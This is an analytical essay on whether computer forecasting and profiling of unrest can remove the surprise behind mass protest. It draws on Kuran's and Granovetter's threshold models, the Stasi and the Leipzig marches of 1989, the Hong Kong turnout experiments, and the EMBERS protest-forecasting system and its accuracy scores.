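# Whether machine prediction of unrest removes the uncertainty that makes mass protest possible

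## Why mass protest can take everyone by surprise

Mass protests have brought down governments that looked secure a few weeks earlier, as in France in 1789, Russia in 1917, Iran in 1979 and across Eastern Europe in 1989. Each time, rulers, opponents and foreign observers were surprised, partly because nobody, including the government, knew how many people were ready to join. Researchers and governments now build computer systems to estimate the chance of unrest, map who knows whom, and score individuals as likely dissidents. These systems might give a government the knowledge that earlier ones lacked, in time to stop a protest before it grows. Whether they can do this depends on what people in the earlier cases kept hidden, and from whom.

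### Hidden preferences

The best-known explanation comes from the economist Timur Kuran, who argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide their dislike for as long as the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a political view that differs from one's private view because of perceived pressure. A government can then be widely hated and widely praised at the same time. Its officials and opponents see the praise, and so does each citizen who is privately fed up and assumes that the neighbours are content.

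There is good evidence that revolutions have surprised rulers, revolutionaries and foreign observers. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran left the country, the CIA judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest. As late as December, with the end of Khomeini's permission to stay in France approaching, his aides were still searching for somewhere else for him to live in exile. In early 1917, weeks before the Tsar fell, Lenin told a Swiss audience that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion. Three days before the Tsar fell, the British ambassador in Petrograd reported some disorders, "but nothing serious". For 1789, Kuran relies on Tocqueville, who concluded from documents of the time that Louis XVI saw the middle class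 as his firmest support, though it went on to form the backbone of the revolt.

### Thresholds, cascades and common knowledge

In Kuran's model, each person decides alone which position to take in public. One voice among millions will not decide who governs, so people consider only the rewards and punishments that come with being known to hold a view, and the discomfort of pretending. The value of publicly taking position *y* for someone whose private position is *x* is V = R(*y*) + N(*y*|*x*), where R is the reputational payoff and N is the satisfaction of being honest. R grows with the number of people already on that side, so each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must already be protesting before that person joins. The more someone dislikes the regime, the lower their threshold.

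In a cascade, each person who joins brings in others whose thresholds are then met. In one of Kuran's illustrations, the regime enjoys unanimous public support. If people come to believe that a tenth of the population backs the opposition, the belief fades and nothing happens. If they come to believe that slightly more than a fifth does, the movement grows until it includes everyone. In another illustration, the society looks the same from the street but has less discontent and a weaker opposition, and no change in expectations, however large, starts a revolution.

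In this model, growing discontent cannot set off a revolution by itself. People's estimate of how many others are ready to revolt, or the risk of siding with them, must also change. Kuran argues that in France and Iran the risk fell because the rulers had eased repression. The Petrograd uprising owed more to coincidence. Food queues, 20,000 locked-out workers, off-duty soldiers and a Women's Day march filled the streets on the same day, and many of the troops guarding the capital were raw recruits. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, Kuran made a similar point about Tunisia, where a street vendor's self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. Tens of people had set themselves on fire before him without setting off an uprising.

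Kuran chose three revolutions because they were unanticipated, so his cases cannot show how often uprisings come as a surprise. Much of the evidence about private opinion under the Shah comes from accounts people gave after he fell, when, as Kuran observes, they had good reason to claim they had opposed him earlier than they did. A growing crowd also does not attract everyone. In *Strategic Interdependence in Political Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2019) experimentally shifted activists' beliefs about turnout before two right-wing rallies in Germany. When they expected more of their own side to come, left-wing activists became keener to march, while right-wing activists became less keen, as if others could do the job for them. But a rally in a democracy carries little of the danger that makes numbers so important under a dictatorship, so this finding probably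 narrows Kuran's model more than it contradicts it.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. If every household in a city received a letter proving that most citizens hated the regime, each would know this, but none could be sure that the neighbours had opened the letter or believed it. A packed square removes that doubt because the people in it can see that everyone else sees the crowd too.

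### Two kinds of ignorance

Preference falsification keeps citizens ignorant of one another, and it keeps the government ignorant of its citizens. These pull in opposite directions.

Citizens hold back from protest when they do not know whether others will join. Kuran told Mounk that the first person to speak out cannot know whether there will be a second, and the second cannot know whether there will be a third. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann 1997) models ten people under a regime that three of them could topple, where each knows only their own cost of joining. Three outcomes are self-consistent: nobody joins, each person joins with a probability of about 4 percent, or each joins with a probability of about 28 percent. The only difference between these outcomes is what the people expect of each other. Such expectations may also be harder to correct in some societies. In an agent-based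 simulation, *Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!*, people in societies with low mobility systematically underestimated the potential for political change.

When a government doesn't know what its citizens think, protest can grow unopposed. In June 1978 the Shah still thought the demonstrators belonged to a fanatical fringe with no wider appeal. Before 1789 the French monarchy tolerated street riots as long as the rioters kept violence to a minimum and stayed out of certain quarters, and its officials mistook this restraint for loyalty. Rulers who misjudge their support respond late, or relax controls at the worst moment.

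If only the government could see a tool's forecasts of unrest, officials would no longer be unsure of the people who might march, but those people would be as unsure of each other as before. Publishing the same forecasts could have the opposite effect, since citizens would learn how many others were discontented. In 1991 Kuran applied the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe and predicted that revolutions would inevitably continue to surprise the world. A private forecasting tool would disprove that prediction if it worked.

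### Leipzig, 1989

East Germany is a useful case because its government fell despite having a secret police whose job was to know what citizens thought. The government had already been surprised once, in June 1953, when half a million people joined a revolt. It put the revolt down by force, and Lohmann writes that mass demonstrations were unheard of for the next 36 years. According to Münkel (2024), in *Herbst ’89 im Blick der Stasi*, the ruling party, the SED, responded to the revolt by setting up a system of regular secret reports on the state of the country, which the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, kept writing until the end of 1989.

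The Leipzig marches grew out of prayers for peace at St Nicholas's Church, held regularly on Monday evenings since 1982. Because the day and place were fixed, anyone who wanted to protest knew where to find others who did, and there was much less need for an organiser. Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, cites the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and his co-authors, who call Leipzig a perfect example of a focal point, meaning a solution people can settle on without talking to each other first.

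Historians date the start of the Monday demonstrations differently. The Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* begins with a gathering on 4 September, while Lohmann and the Chronik der Wende's *Monday demonstrations* begin with 25 September. The figures below come from the Stasi's weekly overviews (which the Stasi Mediathek has put online), the opposition newsletter telegraph (1989), and Lohmann.

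| Date in 1989 | People in Leipzig | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | about 1,200, at the church | Deutschlandmuseum |
| Week of 2 October | more than 20,000 | Stasi Mediathek |
| 9 October | 70,000 | Stasi Mediathek |
| 23 October | 200,000 to 250,000 | telegraph |
| 6 November | more than 300,000 | Lohmann |

Even the secret police had trouble counting the marchers in Leipzig on 2 October. *Information über Demonstrationen im Anschluss an das Montagsgebet in Leipzig*, the Stasi Mediathek's summary of a telegram from the city's Stasi chief, puts the number only at several thousand.

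Police broke up that march with water cannon and, in places, violence. Onlookers learned that thousands of people would turn out and that the state would still use force against them. The following weekend, during East Germany's fortieth anniversary, police beat demonstrators in East Berlin and many other cities. The 70,000 people who came to the centre of Leipzig on 9 October therefore had good reason to expect worse, but the police did not attack. Anyone watching could now see how large the opposition was and that the authorities had held back from using force against it. Two weeks later the police were nearly absent, and members of the opposition group New Forum joined passers-by in a human chain to protect the Stasi building. One marcher quoted in Dale's *Who were 'the people'?* remembered walking into the crowd alone: "I saw police but felt no fear."

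Lohmann interprets the 42 marches, held in five cycles between 1989 and 1991, as an informational cascade. This differs slightly from Kuran's chain of thresholds, in which a bigger crowd makes joining safer. In Lohmann's account, each citizen has some private experience of how bad the regime is, and turnout lets everyone learn from everyone else's experience. How much they learn depends on how turnout compares with what they had expected and on who marches. Onlookers learn a great deal from a march of people with moderate views, but little from one of known radicals. Lohmann argues that the regime could not survive once its character was public, and that the marches then slowly died out because people had less and less to learn from them. The slow decline fits this account, but it would also fit a simpler one in which people go home after they have won.

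Münkel concludes that the Stasi had a very precise picture of the public mood and of how fast the opposition was growing, drawn from informers, opened mail and listening devices. On 31 August the minister, Erich Mielke, asked one of his generals whether a revolt like that of 17 June 1953 was about to break out the next day (Stasi Mediathek, *Dienstbesprechung zwischen Mielke und den Chefs der Bezirksverwaltungen*). Two weeks later his analysts were finding discontent throughout society, according to the archive's introduction to the Stasi Mediathek's *Hinweise auf Reaktionen von SED-Mitgliedern und Funktionären auf die Lage*.

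Much less of this reached the people who could have acted on it. The Stasi's evaluation group wrote 239 domestic reports for the leadership in 1989, and Erich Honecker, the party leader, received 50 of them before his colleagues removed him in October. A separate series of 21 reports on the public mood went mainly to the Stasi's own chiefs. Münkel compared the reports with the minutes of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, and found that only one meeting that year, on opposition plans for the local elections in May, referred to them directly. On 5 September Mielke offered to explain why East Germans were fleeing to the West. Günter Mittag, standing in for the sick Honecker, put him off and cut the discussion short, as Walter Süß recounts in the Bundesarchiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*.

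Ideology also distorted the Stasi's judgment. Mielke thought the civil rights groups were tools of the West, and in June he told his officers that there was no reason for pessimism because NATO was counting on slow erosion rather than sudden overthrow. He was roughly right about NATO but badly misjudged Leipzig. Münkel's findings still do not fully fit the strong version of Kuran's claim, in which nobody knows how discontented the public is, because the Stasi knew that people were angry. But it did not know the number that mattered, which was how many people would come out on a given evening once they had seen others do so.

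### Forecasting, profiling and fast response

The events of 9 October also help to keep apart three activities that discussions of "predicting unrest" tend to merge.

An event forecast gives the probability that a protest or uprising will happen in a given place and period. Nobody in Leipzig needed a computer to make one, since people had marched on the previous Mondays and expected to march again. But the authorities had no forecast of the crowd's size. The party, police and Stasi had intended to break up the demonstration by force. According to Süß's account in the Bundesarchiv volume, two unforeseen things stopped them. A crowd of 70,000 from every part of society made the risk of using violence impossible to calculate, and local leaders would not take that risk without explicit backing from Berlin, where Egon Krenz, the party secretary for security, was preoccupied with the struggle over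 Honecker's future. Better prediction would have dealt with the uncertainty about the crowd's size, but not with Krenz's preoccupation in Berlin.

Profiling means scoring people by how likely they are to organise or join dissent. The Stasi did a version of this by hand, and on 8 October Mielke ordered his officers to update their arrest lists. It is doubtful that the lists could have achieved much. Dale reports in *East Germany 1989*, drawing on research by Opp and his colleagues, that the organised opposition remained marginal to events and did very little to get other people to protest. Dale's own impression was that members of these groups were considerably more likely to march than other citizens. Even so, a list of known dissidents would have left out most of the 70,000 marchers.

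To respond quickly to a crowd, officials have to notice people gathering, get forces to the spot and be willing to give an order. They don't need to have estimated the probability of a protest or identified individuals beforehand. A camera network can pick out a crowd within minutes without having predicted it, and a model that correctly forecasts protest in a capital next week may not indicate who will lead it. Forecasts and profiles help with prevention (repression before a protest happens), while fast response helps with suppression (repression of a protest already under way). A warning several days ahead leaves time to detain organisers or close a square. By the evening of 9 October, the authorities in Leipzig could only choose whether to attack the people in front of them.

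## Whether a tipping point can be calculated in advance

If a government knew everyone's threshold, it could calculate how large a protest would become. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) provides the method. Let r(t) be the share of the population that has joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. At each step, everyone whose threshold has been reached joins, so r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The protest stops growing when F(r) = r, because everyone who hasn't joined has a threshold above r. However, a tiny error in F can completely change the predicted size.

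### A crowd of 100

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One of them has a threshold of 0 and will act alone. The others have thresholds of 1, 2, 3, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have joined.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and the other 99 people stayed the same, the riot would end with one person. The first person would break a window, but nobody else would join a lone rioter. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the original case and a "demented troublemaker" among solid citizens in the second.

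An official who knew 99 of the thresholds exactly, but was wrong about the other by one person, could therefore forecast 100 rioters and see one. Real measurements would be much less accurate. A person's threshold differs from riot to riot because it depends on what they stand to gain or lose by joining each one, and Granovetter thought it difficult to measure thresholds with confidence before people act. People may not even be able to apply their own thresholds, since someone with a threshold of 17 percent might not be able to tell whether 15 or 20 percent of a crowd has joined.

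The evenly spaced crowd is artificial, but a more natural one has the same problem. Granovetter gave 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25, then increased the standard deviation. The final number of rioters rose slowly to about six as the standard deviation approached 12.2, and just beyond that point it jumped to nearly 100. An analyst who knew only that the standard deviation was between 12 and 12.5 would not know which result to expect.

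Who turns up is also a matter of luck. If a city has the same even mix of thresholds as the first crowd, and each gathering is a random 100 of its residents, about 37 percent of gatherings will contain nobody with a threshold of 0. Another 14 percent will contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. Just over half of all gatherings will therefore produce at most one rioter. Friendships make the outcome even harder to calculate. In simulations by Granovetter's co-worker Douglas Danforth, people gave extra weight to what their friends did, and the crowd that would otherwise have rioted in full most often ended with one rioter.

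Some of this fragility comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated people who were likely to join once the crowd passed their threshold but sometimes joined early or dropped out, with an average error of about 3 percent. They set the average threshold at 25 and the standard deviation at 12.2, which is Granovetter's critical point. When people followed their thresholds exactly, a quarter of the crowds of 100 grew to include nearly everyone and the rest failed. With the small errors, practically every crowd grew to include everyone within 25 rounds, because somebody eventually joined early and made the crowd large enough for the next person to join. Crowds of 1,000 took only 10 rounds, but crowds of ten remained hard to predict.

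For a large crowd, forecasters might therefore need only the average and spread of people's thresholds. But Macy and Evtushenko also found a second kind of population, less interested in protest, where small errors made the outcome less predictable. Normally nobody there would start a cascade, but occasionally someone does by chance. They suggest this may help explain surprises like the Arab Spring. Their results come entirely from simulation, and a forecaster would also have to know how erratic real protesters are.

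### Stopping a march without predicting it

A government can stop a protest without knowing how large it would become. If the police detain the person with threshold 5 in the first crowd of 100, the five people with thresholds from 0 to 4 still march. The next person is waiting for six, so no one else joins. In general, removing the person with threshold k limits the protest to k people.

Even one random arrest cuts the expected turnout from 100 to 49.5, because the missing threshold is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. The police can keep the crowd below ten by detaining any one of the ten most willing people. They don't need to know the other 90 thresholds to do this, but forecasting the crowd's size would require all of them.

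In a population of 1,000, with ten people at each threshold from 0 to 99, the ten with a threshold of 0 start. Everyone with a threshold of 10 or less then joins, which brings the crowd to 110, enough for everybody else to join. If any one person is removed, the other 999 still march. To stop this march with the fewest detentions, the police would have to detain all ten people who would go first. If they miss one of the ten, the remaining 991 people still march.

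This robustness depends on whether people respond to the number of protesters or to the percentage of the crowd that has joined. Suppose they respond to the percentage. The ten who start make up 1 percent, which brings out the ten people waiting for 1 percent, and so on until everyone has joined. If the police detain one of the first ten, the remaining nine fall just short of 1 percent and nobody follows them. So a large movement can be as fragile as a small one. Macy and Evtushenko explain that numbers are the right measure when people who stay out don't affect the decision to join, and percentages are right when those people discourage joining. A marcher who is afraid of being singled out by the police probably cares about the number of people nearby. Someone wondering whether the regime will fall may care more about the share of the country that has turned against it, and Kuran's model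 uses shares.

A movement is fragile if at some early step the crowd only just meets the next threshold, and robust if the crowd passes every threshold with people to spare. Detaining a few organisers can end a fragile movement but will hardly affect a robust one. Police would need threshold data to know which kind they face. They can still make the arrests without knowing, and for them a wasted arrest may do far less harm than a missed uprising. Clearing the square early also helps them, because the crowds that Macy and Evtushenko simulated needed time for somebody to bridge a gap by chance.

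These calculations hold other people's thresholds fixed when the police arrest someone. Granovetter noted that the arrival of a large police contingent makes joining riskier but may also make it more attractive to people with a particular ideology.

### Kuran's case for permanent surprise

Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, extended the argument about past revolutions to those still to come. The model in his 1989 article helps to show what a forecaster would be up against. In it, a person sides with the opposition when

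F(S) − f(1 − S) > N(1 − x) − N(x).

Here S is the share of society that the person expects to side with the opposition. F and f are now the rewards for being known as a supporter of the opposition and of the government, and each grows with that side's share. The private preference x runs from 0, complete agreement with the government, to 1, complete agreement with the opposition. N is still the satisfaction of being honest, so the right-hand side is how much of that satisfaction the person would lose by joining the opposition. It is negative for people who privately prefer the opposition.

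Better data could do most to reveal people's private preferences (x). Kuran argued in *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, written for Project Syndicate during the Arab uprisings, that unforeseen uprisings are possible wherever repression keeps people from expressing their preferences openly. But surveys can get around people's caution. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked some students in Hong Kong directly about sensitive opinions, and asked others only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so that nobody had to admit to any particular one. The two methods gave about the same answer for three of the four opinions. The exception was support for violence in pursuit of political rights. About 22 percent admitted to it when asked directly, but the list method gave an estimate of about 39 percent. The list method can estimate how common a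 hidden opinion is in a group without showing who holds it, so it would help with forecasting but not with profiling. Hong Kong in 2016 was also much freer than the dictatorships Kuran had in mind, and people there had less reason to suspect a trick.

Even a forecaster who knew everyone's x would not know S, which is a belief about other people and can change in an afternoon. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, modelled a small revolutionary group that uses violence to persuade the public that anti-government feeling is widespread. His model has one self-consistent outcome in which a revolution may happen and another in which it certainly will not. A forecaster cannot work out which of the two a society is in from data about discontent alone, and would also have to know what people expect of each other and whether somebody is about to do something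 dramatic enough to change those expectations.

Granovetter described a test by David Dozier, who studied when women in 23 Korean villages first took up family planning. Dozier estimated thresholds from women's characteristics in 18 villages and used them to predict the outcome in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, his predictions were worse than those of ordinary statistical methods. Once they explained more than half, his predictions improved dramatically, and many were close to perfect. This suggests that a forecaster can do well with quite imperfect data. But some of the characteristics could only have been measured after the event. Dozier also had ten years of records, and the women he studied did not risk arrest, as protesters often do.

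The *American Journal of Sociology* published Kuran's article in a symposium on prediction, with articles by Randall Collins and Charles Tilly and three comments. Collins treated the Soviet collapse as something sociologists could predict. Tilly doubted that revolutions follow one recurring pattern and wanted researchers to explain the separate links in each sequence of events. An essay on the History News Network site helps explain why Kuran and Collins disagreed so sharply about the same revolutions. It contrasts "tipping point" revolutions, in which crowds gather until the authorities give way, with the theory of state breakdown, which traces revolutions to long-term causes. The essay's author had used the state breakdown theory to predict the anti-Soviet revolutions of 1989–91. Jack Goldstone, who helped develop that theory, argued in *Predicting Revolutions* that observers could and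 should have foreseen them.

These positions are more compatible than they look, because a state can visibly weaken for decades while nobody can name the week in which crowds will fill the streets. The French sociologist François Chazel gives Kuran's side some credit because too much remains uncertain, above all whether people will mobilise. A warning that covers decades might persuade a ruler to reform or to hire more police, but the police could not use it to decide which night to close the square.

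### Whether bigger crowds attract people

Granovetter and Kuran assume that people become more willing to join as others do. Cantoni and colleagues tested this before Hong Kong's annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016. A week beforehand, they asked students at one university whether they planned to march, and paid a small bonus to those who correctly guessed how many of the other students in the study planned to. The true figure was 17 percent. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students this figure, then asked everybody how many would actually go. Two weeks after the march, they asked the students whether they had gone. The results cover the 1,234 local students who completed all three surveys.

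| Student's first guess | Effect of hearing "17 percent" on expected turnout | Marched, not told | Marched, told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17 percent | up 4.5 points | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17 percent | down 9.5 points | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students became less likely to go when they learned that the march was more popular than they had thought, and more likely to go when they learned that it was less popular. Overall, each extra percentage point of expected turnout cut a student's own chance of marching by about 0.55 points.

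Only 37 students marched, and one cell of the table contains a single marcher, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. The direction is more convincing because it appears in both groups. The most obvious bias would also produce the opposite effect, since a student who wanted to please the researchers would be more likely to report marching after hearing that it was popular.

Cantoni and colleagues found some support for three explanations. If enough people are going anyway, each student can leave the protesting to others. The students also thought a bigger march was more likely to provoke a violent crackdown, though also more likely to succeed. And a small march is a better place to show your friends how committed you are. Granovetter had described people like these, cautious rioters who join when half the crowd has joined but leave when nine-tenths have, for fear of reprisals. He noted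 that a crowd containing them may never settle at a stable size.

Canen and Chakraborty (2022), in *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation*, raise a technical objection to the experiment. Students earned the bonus only for a guess within two percentage points of the truth, so their best strategy was to name the single most likely turnout. That may differ from the average of all the turnouts a student thinks possible. In their example, a student thinks 14 percent is the most likely turnout, but the average is 27 percent because a very large march is also possible. Hearing "17 percent" raises the student's most likely turnout but lowers the average. If students act on the average, some of those who seemed to expect a bigger march actually expected a smaller one, and their staying at home fits the usual assumption. Canen and Chakraborty estimate that this could apply to more than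 a third of the students.

This objection is weaker for the students who guessed too high. With the family of belief curves used in the example, anyone whose most likely figure is above 17 percent also has an average above 17 percent, so the news lowers both. Attendance changed most in this group.

Evidence from democracies is mixed. In *Free-Riding for Future*, Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021) ran a similar experiment with 1,510 potential climate protesters in Germany's four largest cities. Each extra point of expected turnout reduced participation by 0.67 points. But the left-wing activists in the German rally experiment by Hager and colleagues became keener to march when they expected more of their own side to attend.

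None of these protests was an attempt to bring down a dictatorship. Cantoni and colleagues expect the opposite result in a one-off uprising that will either topple the regime or fail. They argue that where protest is plainly illegal, a crackdown is almost certain whatever the size of the crowd, so a bigger crowd only makes each person safer. That seems right, but the experiment did not test it. The experiment also changed students' expectations the day before the protest, whereas the people in Granovetter's square respond to a crowd they can see. A forecaster who assumes that every large turnout will attract a larger one is probably wrong about regular marches in partly free places, but may be right about the uprisings that governments fear most.

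### When the forecast becomes public

The figure of 17 percent was a kind of forecast, and it was far too high, since 3 percent of the students marched. Telling students the figure did not cause the shortfall, because only 11 of the 401 who were not told it marched. Total turnout was also lower than expected. A headline three days before the march said that the organisers expected 100,000 people, and about 26,000 came. Cantoni and colleagues suspect that people stayed away because of news that morning that the bookseller who was due to lead the march had pulled out in fear for his safety. The mainland authorities had earlier arrested him and later returned him. A survey taken a week before the march could not have allowed for that news.

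Publishing a forecast creates a further problem, because people may respond to it. Suppose the people in the altered crowd of 100, in which nobody has a threshold of 1, rely on a published number instead of looking around. If they believe a forecast of one, one person comes, but if they believe a forecast of 100, every threshold is met and all 100 come, so either forecast would be correct. A published forecast can therefore coordinate protesters who would otherwise have waited for each other.

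If people behave like the Hong Kong students, a forecast of high turnout will reduce turnout. Suppose people in a city expect 10 percent of residents to march, and 10 percent would. If they believed a forecast of 20 percent, turnout would fall to 4.5 percent at the Hong Kong rate. The only forecast that could come true is 10 percent, which people already expect.

A forecast can also deter people by showing them that the police know the time and place. If the police act on it and no crowd forms, an accurate warning will look like a false alarm.

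These effects all require people to believe the number, and they may have little reason to. Police estimates of Hong Kong's July marches are consistently lower than independent ones, and organisers' estimates are consistently higher, with the two sometimes differing by hundreds of thousands of people. A government that privately expected an enormous crowd would have good reason to say nothing or to publish a smaller number. Citizens who understand this would not treat a low official forecast as strong evidence that few of their neighbours were ready to march, so it would do little to reassure or discourage them.

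## Forecasting protests a few days ahead

A crowd can't gather unless people know where and when to come, so unions, parties and student groups often announce their marches in advance, and anyone who reads the announcement can predict the march. EMBERS, one of the best-documented systems for forecasting protests, depended heavily on such announcements. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded it, and a group of American universities and companies built it. In November 2012 it began sending warnings for ten Latin American countries. It forecast the city and day of a protest, while earlier systems had forecast unrest by country and month. Its users were analysts who studied the region, not the governments that faced the protests.

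### How EMBERS produced a warning

*'Beating the News' with EMBERS*, by Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, describes a four-stage system. In the ingest stage, it collected about 15 gigabytes of public data a day, including tweets, news, blogs, exchange rates and the number of people using Tor, a network that hides its users' identity and location. In the enrichment stage, language software identified the people, places and dates mentioned in each text. *Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators*, by Muthiah, Huang and colleagues (2016), gives the example of a tweet sent on 10 June 2014 about getting together on Friday. The software would interpret "Friday" as 13 June.

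Five models then used the results. The planned-protest model looked for announcements by searching for phrases such as "plan to strike" in several languages and keeping only sentences that also mentioned a future date. It ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets. It also searched Facebook for event pages containing the word "protest" or a synonym.

The volume-based model counted protest-related words in tweets and news, and combined the counts with exchange rates, Tor use and other data to estimate the probability of unrest in each country. The dynamic query expansion model started from a few words such as "protest" and "march", found the words people used with them, and searched again with those. This let it detect new grievances, such as a toilet paper shortage that led to protests in Venezuela in 2014. The cascades model followed chains of tweets, in which one person posts on a topic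 and their followers soon do the same. It used the size and duration of these chains to estimate the probability of a protest the next day.

The baseline model did not use current news. If the same kind of protest had happened in the same place on the same weekday at least twice in the previous three months, the model predicted two weeks in advance that it would happen again.

In the fusion stage, EMBERS removed duplicate warnings, used records of past protests to fill in missing details, and dropped warnings with low predicted scores. If a model predicted an improbable combination of place, cause and people, this stage could replace the city with a nearby one that had a stronger history of protest. These corrections probably raised the average score, but they shifted warnings towards places with past protests, which is unhelpful when the unrest is new.

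EMBERS sent about 40 warnings a day. One warning, sent on 27 December 2013, gave a 0.87 probability that members of an ethnic group would protest about energy and resources in Quito, Ecuador, on 4 January. The protest took place on 2 January, and a newspaper reported it on 5 January.

Each warning that matched a real protest received a quality score from 0 to 4, with up to one point each for the date, the location, the type of event and the kind of people involved. If the predicted date was d days away from the true one, the date score was

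1 − min(d, 7)/7.

The Quito warning had the date wrong by two days, so it earned 0.71 for the date. For location, a warning earned a third of a point each for the right country, state and city. For event type, it earned partial credit for the right reason and for correctly predicting whether the protest would be violent. It earned the last point for naming the right category of people, such as students or farmers. If the Quito warning was also right about violence, it scored 3.71 out of 4.

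The warnings did not predict how many people would come, so the score did not account for turnout. The authorities in Leipzig in 1989 would have learned little from such a warning.

### What the scores measured

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, compiled a monthly list of protests from newspaper reports and compared it with the warnings. Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, reported these results:

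| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Mean lead time (days) | 3.89 | 7.54 | 9.76 | 7 |
| Mean quality score | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Recall is the share of real protests that EMBERS warned about, and precision is the share of its warnings that were correct. At the month 36 rates, if MITRE's list contained 1,000 protests, EMBERS would have matched 790 and missed 210. It would have sent about 908 warnings, of which about 118 would have matched no protest on the list.

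A forecaster can usually raise precision by accepting lower recall, or the reverse. Between months 12 and 24, precision rose from 0.59 to 0.94 while recall fell from 0.80 to 0.65. Some analysts wanted as many warnings as possible and sorted through them by hand, while others wanted only the most reliable ones, so the developers let analysts adjust the system.

These are good results, but they overstate how much warning a government would have had. Lead time was measured from the forecast to the newspaper report, not to the protest itself. The Quito warning had a lead time of nine days but gave only six days' notice. A warning sent after a protest could still count as a forecast if the newspapers had not yet reported the protest. The baseline model probably also raised the average lead time, since it always warned two weeks ahead. In March 2014, the planned-protest model on its own had a mean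 lead time of 4.08 days.

The predicted date could also be off by up to seven days. Police who closed a square in Quito on 4 January would have been two days late. The more lenient matching rules required only that the warning and the protest be in the same country, so a warning about São Paulo could match a protest at the other end of Brazil, though it would lose most of its location score. The stricter rules required them to be within 300 kilometres of each other.

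Where protests are common, it is easy to match a warning to a protest within seven days. If a country averages one protest a week, at random times, a date picked without any information has an 88 percent chance of falling within seven days of a protest, before or after. MITRE could match each protest to only one warning, so EMBERS could not have scored well by issuing huge numbers of guesses. But the ten countries it covered had hundreds of protests a month in total, and high precision is much easier there than in a country where protest is rare.

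Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared EMBERS with a simpler model they built, which generated warnings only from the rate of protests over the previous three months. From September to December 2013, the simpler model's quality score was about 2.5, against about 3.2 for EMBERS. When they scored location by distance, the gap narrowed to about 0.5. EMBERS also produced almost twice as many perfect forecasts in 2013. The extra data therefore made the warnings noticeably more exact, but a list of recent protests was enough to score more than half the available points.

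The developers also tested EMBERS on surprising events, by picking out months when one type of protest in a country was far more common than the previous three months would suggest, such as June 2013 in Brazil. EMBERS beat the simple rule on these too. However, the test treated the whole month as the surprise, so a warning sent on 20 June about a march on 22 June would count as a success even though large protests had been going on for days.

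### Announced, recurring and spontaneous protest

Muthiah and colleagues, looking back over four years of EMBERS, sorted protests by whether a forecaster could know the cause and the timing:

| | Cause known | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing known** | Planned events | Recurring events |
| **Timing unknown** | Spontaneous events | "Black swan" events |

Planned events are those that organisers announce. Recurring events happen at a regular time and place, like the weekly gatherings of mothers whose children disappeared under the dictatorships in Argentina and Chile. The grid fits these gatherings only loosely, because their cause is known. Spontaneous protests start when something, such as a video of police brutality, sets off a familiar grievance. Black swans are events that almost nobody foresees, such as the rise of Islamic State, the example in *EMBERS at 4 years*.

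EMBERS's developers looked into the background of 288 protests in its region. They found advance notice of 225, classified 49 as spontaneous, and could not classify the other 14. Even so, the planned-protest model caught only 51 percent of all protests in March 2014, and 73 percent of its forecasts were correct. The share of protests it caught ranged from 3 percent in El Salvador to 80 percent in Argentina and Chile. News and blogs revealed more planned protests than Twitter and Facebook did, and revealed them earlier.

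A protest announcement informs the public as well as the government, so it creates some of the common knowledge that a cautious citizen lacks. Software that collects these announcements saves officials a lot of reading, but it doesn't show them what people privately think, and they still have to guess how many will come.

EMBERS missed the start of the June 2013 protests in Brazil, which began over a rise in public transport fares from 3 reais to 3.20 and grew into demonstrations by millions of people against corruption, government spending and police brutality. It then tracked the protests as they grew and spread from city to city. On 26 June it warned of a protest in Fortaleza, where about 5,000 people clashed with police near a football stadium the next day. About 68 percent of its warnings in this period came from the planned-protest model, so by then it was relying largely on calls to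 march in the press and on social media.

The planned-protest model still did worse in Brazil than in Venezuela the following year, because many of the Brazilian protests were not planned. It could supply most of EMBERS's warnings and still miss a large share of the protests. For a government that wants to stop a movement while it is small, the missed opening weeks matter more than the good forecasts in late June, when everyone in Brazil already knew that the country was in revolt.

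EMBERS came closer to catching a movement early in Venezuela in February 2014. It detected some of the first calls to protest around San Cristóbal, where students were angry about an attempted rape on a campus. It also correctly forecast that people from schools and universities would take part and that the protests would turn violent. But protests had already begun in January, after the murder of a former Miss Venezuela. One EMBERS warning, for a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February, drew on an article published the day before, and the warning's automatic summary mentioned a march to the Interior Ministry on the 18th.

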